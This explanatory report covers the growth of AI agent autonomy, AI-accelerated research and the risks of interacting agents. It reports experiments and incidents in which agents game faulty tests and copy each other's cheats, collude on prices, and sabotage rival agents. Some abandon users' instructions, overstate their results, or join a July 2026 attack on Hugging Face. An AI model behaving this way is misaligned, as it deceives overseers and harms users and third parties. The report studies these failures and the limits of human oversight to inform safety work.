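Here t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an imaginary agent with H = 4 hours and b = 1, the curve gives:

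| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

The 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, which on this curve requires a task four times shorter. On a flatter curve with b = 0.5, the task would have to be sixteen times shorter, or 15 minutes. Even with b = 1, a 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

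The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the agent completes some of them much more reliably than others. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons measure the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. So Kimi K2.6's hundred customised CVs wouldn't show a long time horizon, even if they would take one person weeks.

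The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The contractors know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

### A faster trend, depending on where it starts

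In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the new doubling times. The last column converts them into growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
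| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row changes little partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of about 5 to 11 times a year.

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the new tasks. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But progress also sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate measure that combines many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The 131-day figure is probably the most useful summary, though it depends on a fairly small number of models.

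### Beyond sixteen hours

METR's tasks have since become too easy for the best models. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and few are left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and the new model had reached half that by March. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. Choices in the analysis also matter more at this range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical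 model cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less.

In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By August it had no time horizon for some later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Time horizons are therefore a good record of progress up to early 2026, but they are not dependable for the strongest agents since then.

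Other measures still show improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the trend for reasoning models that preceded OpenAI's Astra models. But the index has no natural unit, so the score can't be converted into hours.

### How much freedom people give

METR's agents work without human interruption, whereas in real use people approve actions, change their minds and ask for small tasks. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the longest turns nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable.

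Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners do, and they also interrupt it more often, but this comparison doesn't measure how fast autonomy is rising overall. If enough beginners join, the average user could require approval more often even while each individual comes to require it less.

Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, and that even these were far shorter than the nearly five-hour tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate in METR's tests.

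The comparison with METR is weaker than it looks. Suppose the agent works five times as fast as a person, so that a five-hour human task takes it one hour. A 42-minute turn, about the longest in a thousand when Anthropic made the comparison, then covers three and a half hours of human work. Users may also want better odds of success than 50%. On the illustrative curve with b = 1, a five-hour horizon at 50% falls to an hour and a quarter at 80%. This agent would do that much work in 15 minutes, so by the 80% standard some users already let it run longer than it is reliable.

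A turn can also be short because the request was small, such as renaming a function, or because the agent stopped itself. When the agent stopped itself in Anthropic's sample, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches, and 12% of the time it was to ask for missing passwords or access. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

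The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, though the models had presumably not become less capable. This supports Anthropic's view that something besides capability affects how long agents run. But Anthropic suggests the decline came partly from new users and people returning to work after holiday hobby projects. Similar changes could explain part of the earlier rise, so that rise may not reflect growing trust.

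The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The success rate should have fallen if people had been giving the agent too much freedom. However, newer models arrived in the same months, so the figures could equally show people giving the agent more freedom as it improved. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgment of which sessions succeeded.

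An overhang probably exists for some users, such as those who keep approving routine actions because that is the default setting. Nobody can tell its size from this study. A better test would randomly assign approval settings to similar users of the same model, then compare how much work the agents completed and how many mistakes they made.

### Changing one thing at a time

Agents in METR's tests don't need human approval to act, so permission can't explain the growth in time horizons, but the harness might. METR checked this when it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks with both. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

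| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Switching between the Vivaria and Inspect software changed a model's horizon by a factor of about 1.5 at most, while switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied it by 31 on Vivaria and 45 on Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on Vivaria, so the software matters a little, but it can't explain most of the trend.

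This comparison probably understates the effect of a good harness, because both systems were built for the same kind of testing. In Du and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.5-35B, switching between three harnesses changed the score by up to 6.8 points, about as much as another round of reinforcement learning did. A better harness may therefore matter as much as one more round of training, though much less than several generations of models.

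Models can also improve for several reasons. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including time horizons. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models have had more reinforcement learning, but they also write more tokens before they answer, so the trend alone can't show how much of the faster improvement comes from training and how much from extra computation at the time of use.

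An agent may do more per prompt when the user knows the task well, even if the model stays the same. In its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic rated how much each user appeared to know about the task. A novice's prompt led to about five actions by the agent, while an expert's led to about twelve. After Anthropic controlled for model family, type of work and several other factors, each step up its five-point scale was still associated with 9% more actions. The study was observational, so experts may differ from novices in other ways, but it suggests that clear instructions can lead the same agent to do more work.

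Adding agents has the least consistent effect. When Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups similar budgets, the groups performed about as well as single agents on average, but much better in financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft.

On this evidence, better models are the main reason agents can do longer tasks. Human habits and product settings have more influence on how long agents run in practice. The relative importance of the other causes is uncertain because each study covers different models and tasks.

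### Computing power for more agents

More computing power lets people run more agents and lets each agent try more things. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. At those rates, agent capacity doubles about every five and a half months and raw computing power about every nine. Agent capacity grew faster because the speed at which a chip can run a model depends on more than its calculations per second, and newer chips have improved more at running agents than their calculation speed suggests.

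However, this extra capacity doesn't necessarily increase autonomy. A company could use it to run 4.6 times as many agents, or to have the same number produce 4.6 times as much text, and in either case a person might still approve every action. If the company instead used it to make agents check their work more carefully, it could have fewer agents than before.

Computing capacity limits how large groups of agents can become. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. Their calculation uses projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need, and delays in building data centres could hold back some of this capacity. A group of 10,000 agents, like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem,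 would be a tiny fraction of that total.

Demand for tokens appears to be rising much faster than supply, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. In one extreme case, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply it by 4,096. No company could sustain that growth for long while total computing capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, so some groups of agents may soon have to compete for computing power.

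### Why the three methods are hard to separate

Learning, stored knowledge and formal reasoning each help agents in at least some tests, but no study appears to have separated their contributions to the overall rise in autonomy. METR's time horizons come closest to measuring that rise, but each reflects the combined effect of what the agent has learned and any notes and checks it uses during the task.

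The effects may also depend on each other. Suppose an old model solves 20% of the files in a billing migration and a new one solves 40%. Adding shared memory raises the old model's score to 25% and the new model's to 60%, because the new model makes better use of the stored notes. Together, the two changes add 40 points. If the company upgrades the model first, the model seems to contribute 20 points and the memory 20. If it adds memory first, the memory seems to contribute 5 points and the model 35. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much each change contributed.

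Adding a formal checker as a third factor gives eight combinations of old or new model, with or without memory, and with or without a checker. Running all eight on the same long tasks, with the same computing budget, would at least show how the effects combine. The studies of memory and checking tend to vary one part of one system. They can show that the part helped in that system, but adding up their results would count some improvements twice and miss others.

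### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Agents that help build better models could make autonomy rise even faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this has started. A small METR team spent eleven weeks inside the company, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

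Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR's rough guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, which implies that progress would have been only about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help.

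METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors influenced the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that if unreleased models are excluded, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting acceleration.

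Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers progress faster. METR took no payment, and it states what kinds of evidence it had to leave out. An acceleration seems likely, but estimates of its size and of the share due to AI rest largely on METR's judgement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra reads METR's assessment to mean that the company has already crossed that threshold.

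### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra explains that if overall progress doubles, researchers must have more than doubled their pace, because progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so researchers would have to improve their methods three times as fast.

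Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and AI can't create more chips to run the experiments on. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate would take nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, then raises this to perhaps 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

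Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, describes the estimate as very uncertain. The estimate depends heavily on how much labour contributes to discovery. If labour accounts for 70% instead of half, tripling the rate would take only about five times as much labour.

Direct measurements vary just as widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) estimated from code output that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, or between 2.33 and 2.66 times under one set of assumptions. This estimate could still be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

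Experiments can have the opposite problem. In February, METR (2026) concluded that its study of software developers probably underestimated the benefit of AI. The study was missing some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably some of the developers who use AI most.

### What still needs people

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure combines steering and contributing, so it doesn't show how much people did. The company's position may be changing. In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

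Epoch AI tested a harder part of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could invent one.

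Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This test covered only two questions and the other covered a single method, and the models they used are no longer the newest. Still, both tests are consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they had seen "signs of life" and that such contributions might come soon.

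Agents can speed up research a great deal before they can do it alone. In a hypothetical project, researchers spend 80 days writing code and running experiments and 20 days choosing questions and judging results. If agents cut the first part to 8 days, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Choosing questions and judging results still takes people 20 days, which is now a larger share of the project. Even if agents did the first part instantly, the project would be at most five times as fast unless they could also take over some of those 20 days of work.

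## What new risks arise when autonomous agents interact?

An agent that behaves well on its own can behave badly around other agents. It may copy their cheating, overload a shared computer along with every other copy of its model, agree with competitors to raise prices, or sabotage an agent whose instructions conflict with its own. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026, but in July 2026 a large group of agents attacked a real company.

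### One cheat in the shared record

Agents that build on each other's work can pick up bad methods as easily as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each before running it.

Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail, much like a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions banned writing code for particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

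In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents. Each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two figures don't prove that agents copied each other. They come from live teams, where nobody controlled which agents saw a cheat, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. So in later experiments, Vaid wrote the records and changed one detail at a time. The table shows how many agents cheated at each number of accepted cheats in the record.

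| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The agents in each row had the same kinds of problems and the same rules, so this is strong evidence that seeing a cheat caused more cheating. The 44% in the first row is probably due to a sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, where neither group had a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had not read it.

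Agents copy cheats both because the cheats were approved and because they learn a method that works. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

The effect also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%), so the influence seems to have been mostly in the context window.

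Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker causal evidence than the edited records, because Vaid did not randomly choose which agents had cheating neighbours. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, rising from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another. If the 44% and 2% cover both problems, part of the gap comes from differences between the problems rather than from the neighbours.

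The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. About 80% of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They took programs by small models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and showed them to other models working on different tasks. After seeing ten programs from one such cheater, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the cheater used a different trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in only 19%. On some hard tasks, cheating continued along a chain of agents after the original cheater had left, and in one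 chain the justifications written into the code became more persuasive.

It is therefore well established, at least in programming tests, that cheating can spread between agents, but a model's resistance to one cheat is little evidence that it will resist another. Cheating can spread when a shared memory shows agents each other's work and an automatic check accepts wrong answers.

### When every copy makes the same choice

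Copies of one model share learned habits, so they often respond to a situation the same way. This is why 18 of the 30 agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment gave their separate lines of work the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

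Identical choices cause more trouble when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Requesting often is a reasonable strategy for one agent, but it fails when every agent uses it.

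Similarity also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of making a disastrous investment. On average, one will do so, however similar the agents are. If they choose independently, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always choose alike, as copies of the same agent might, all ten will fail one time in ten, and spreading money among them gives no protection.

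Anthropic's examples show that this happens, but not how often, and several come from single runs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their histories and models will differ.

Using models from different companies may do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. But Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this finding depends on how researchers calculate the agreement expected by chance.

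Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their results are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Each model still averages 80%, but they now match on 72.5% of questions because some questions are harder than others.

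When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the questions, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared. However, this correction can also hide real similarity, because if every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will just look difficult. It is therefore hard to say how much protection a mixture of models gives.

### Agreeing on a price

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a market can win customers by slightly undercutting each other, which normally pushes prices down. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list.

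The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are more ambiguous, because sellers that compete fiercely can also end up charging the same price. Prices above the competitive level harm customers, and Anthropic doesn't report how far prices rose.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured this for agents that could see past prices but not send messages. They begin with a standard model of why a seller would keep its price high. If two sellers collude, each earns a profit C every round. A seller that undercuts the other earns a larger profit D once, but then both return to the competitive profit N. Let δ be the value of a dollar next round compared with a dollar now. Colluding pays if:

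δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

For example, if C = 10, D = 16 and N = 6, colluding pays when δ is at least 0.6. A patient seller with δ = 0.9 would keep its price high, while an impatient one with δ = 0.3 would undercut. The patient seller would then have little reason to cooperate either.

The experiments broadly fit this model. Unless the table shows a difference, the agents used the same language model and instructions that favoured long-term profit.

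| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike | 22% |
| Two, one of them short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on prices | 7% |
| Two, using a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences between agents often weaken collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Anthropic does not report results by group size, so it is unclear whether its agents would have kept prices high in the larger groups without messages.

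Agents collude mainly because they aim to maximise profit and draw on what they have learned about markets. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically revising agents' prompts to increase profit made their unspoken collusion more stable, and that the revised prompts had the same effect in new markets. Further training can also contribute. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes versions of Claude that formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending business. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left this training out for Opus 4.8.

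Agents can collude in simulations, but Keppo and colleagues point out that there is little public data on what happens in real markets because companies have only recently begun to use language models for pricing.

### One program, three languages

Suppose three managers each ask an agent to rewrite the same billing program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript, without telling the agents about each other. Anthropic ran a similar test 120 times for each model, with three copies of the model working on the same program for four hours.

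Every model soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing it. The agents shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and sometimes disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic recorded whether each conflict ended by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up) or by a truce that all three accepted, or never ended.

| Model | How the conflicts ended |
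|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs |

Newer models were better at recognising that other agents had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human. But Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. More capable agents can do damage faster, so a later truce may not undo all of it.

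Agents can also agree to a truce that ignores what their users wanted. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks. In the billing example, two managers would find that their agents had abandoned their instructions under an agreement no person had approved.

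This kind of conflict is possible when agents are persistent and free to change a shared system. An agent that has learned to work around obstacles may treat another agent as an obstacle. The test was repeated many times, which makes the results fairly reliable for this test, but its three incompatible instructions guaranteed a conflict. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use but doesn't say how common that behaviour is.

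### The July 2026 attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

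Training and shared memory both seem to have contributed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an earlier training run sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. The messages then let agents build on each other's discoveries.

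The incident is the best evidence that agents can organise a harmful project without a person asking them to, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the group changed its members. Anderson suggests that the agents most likely to find the messages were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted badly behaved agents as well as making them worse. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the same agents might have behaved differently in an ordinary product.

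### Agents that warned each other

Contact between agents can also make them safer. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six OpenClaw agents that had email, permanent storage and full command-line access. Some researchers made ordinary requests and others tried to manipulate the agents. The study recorded ten kinds of failure and six cases of safe behaviour.

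In one of the safe cases, an agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and another agent, Mira. Doug warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy, though nobody had told them to. They used the same model and had the same owner, which may have made it easier for them to trust each other.

In a less fortunate case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" in an online document, then added malicious instructions to it. Ash followed them, tried to shut down other agents, and passed the document on. The kind of contact that let Doug share a warning can therefore also spread an attack. These individual cases show what can happen, but not which outcome is more likely.

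Harmful ideas can spread between agents, a risk that Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) call "real but currently limited". In *Mind Viruses*, they tried to design ideas that would persuade each agent to pass them on, and put one agent with such an idea into a group of six working on a software project. They used an automated search to find persuasive versions, but harmful ideas still spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completely resisted an ideology of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible. A short warning in the prompt gave nearly total protection.

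Agents influenced each other even less on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the network when it had about 2.6 million members. The agents posted and replied a great deal, but they hardly changed what they wrote in response to votes or to each other, and no lasting leaders emerged.

Laboratory tests may therefore exaggerate how strongly agents affect each other. Agents could not pass Vaid's problems honestly, and Anthropic's three agents could not all succeed. But Moltbook is only partly reassuring, because its members had no joint project or shared memory. A coding team has both, and an agent has much more reason to copy a working program than to adopt a stranger's opinions.

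### Is the fault in the agents or in the group?

Making each agent safer should be enough if these failures are just individual failures multiplied, but a group of safe agents could still be dangerous if the failures are properties of the group.

A word game supports the second view. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired up agents and had each choose one of two words. Both agents gained points if their words matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its recent rounds. Nearly every group of agents eventually settled on one word.

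Populations did not always settle on the word that individual agents preferred. Four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", yet with two of the models, populations settled on "her", and with the other two, they settled on "his". Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Beyond a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, a population that reached agreement always chose the same word. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) similarly finds that larger groups, of up to 500 agents, are at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as groups of 50.

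Groups of agents can also act less ethically than a single agent would. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to groups using the same model. One task, based on a real case in which a lender had paid a settlement over discriminatory loans, was to increase a bank's profits. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents refused more tasks, but this explained only about 22% of the difference. Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. When an agent raised objections, the others often stopped emailing it.

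The opposing argument is that an agent responds to whatever is in its context window, and other agents' messages are just part of that. In many of Vaid's experiments, each agent worked alone with a prepared file. Flint and colleagues obtained their results for large populations by measuring how a model chose after every possible history, then simulating thousands of agents that chose the same way. The group's surprising choice followed entirely from how individual agents responded to what they remembered.

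Better individual agents can narrow the ethics gap between groups and single agents, but not always. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a hospital task. On a task about recommending news articles, the gap stayed at 0.14 because the new model improved single agents and groups equally.

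The individual view is probably right about where much of the behaviour comes from, but it is a poor guide to testing. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, as Vaid's lone agents did, and never see each other's work, about one will cheat on average, and the chance that at least one will is 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶ = 0.69). If the system accepts that agent's work and shows it to the team, and 94% of agents then cheat, the average across all runs rises to about ten in the next round, while someone who had tested only lone agents would expect one.

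Tests in which an agent sees other agents' work would catch this problem, but not every group failure. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for other Claude agents. Even a well-trained agent that would refuse the whole job may have no reason to refuse its own part, because the information that shows the job is harmful is spread across the group.

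## What must human oversight of many agents cover?

Oversight means that people can see what agents do, judge it, and correct or stop it. A developer with one agent can do this by approving each action. That was impossible for the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, whose agents sent 2.7 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or about 85 people reading nonstop for all 88 hours of the run.

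Those readers would still have missed most of the agents' work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens in total, and reading all of it at 250 words a minute would have taken about 74,000 people the same 88 hours. Each of the 85 message readers would have seen only about 1% of the messages, so they could all have missed a harmful plan spread over many messages.

### When approval becomes a reflex

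Small groups can also outpace a reviewer. Suppose each of the five subagents in the billing migration asks for approval every 30 seconds. The developer gets ten requests a minute but can answer only six, at ten seconds each. If the agents keep working while they wait, 240 requests have piled up after an hour. If they stop until they get an answer, the group works at 60% of its normal speed.

Under this pressure, people tend to approve work without checking it properly. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who trust automated output too much (automation bias) or approve by reflex after too many requests. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can happen long before a serious mistake gets through, so a clean record doesn't prove that the reviews are working.

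Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Pausing two of the five subagents would reduce the load to six requests a minute, which the developer could just manage, but the company would lose much of the speed it wanted from using a group of agents.

People already supervise agents less closely on complex work than on simple work. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that people had some involvement in 87% of the simplest actions that agents took through its API, but only 67% of the most complex ones. The true figures may be lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

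### What people can still do

Reading a random sample is a quick way to find common problems. If a fraction q of the messages shows a problem, the chance that a sample of n messages includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

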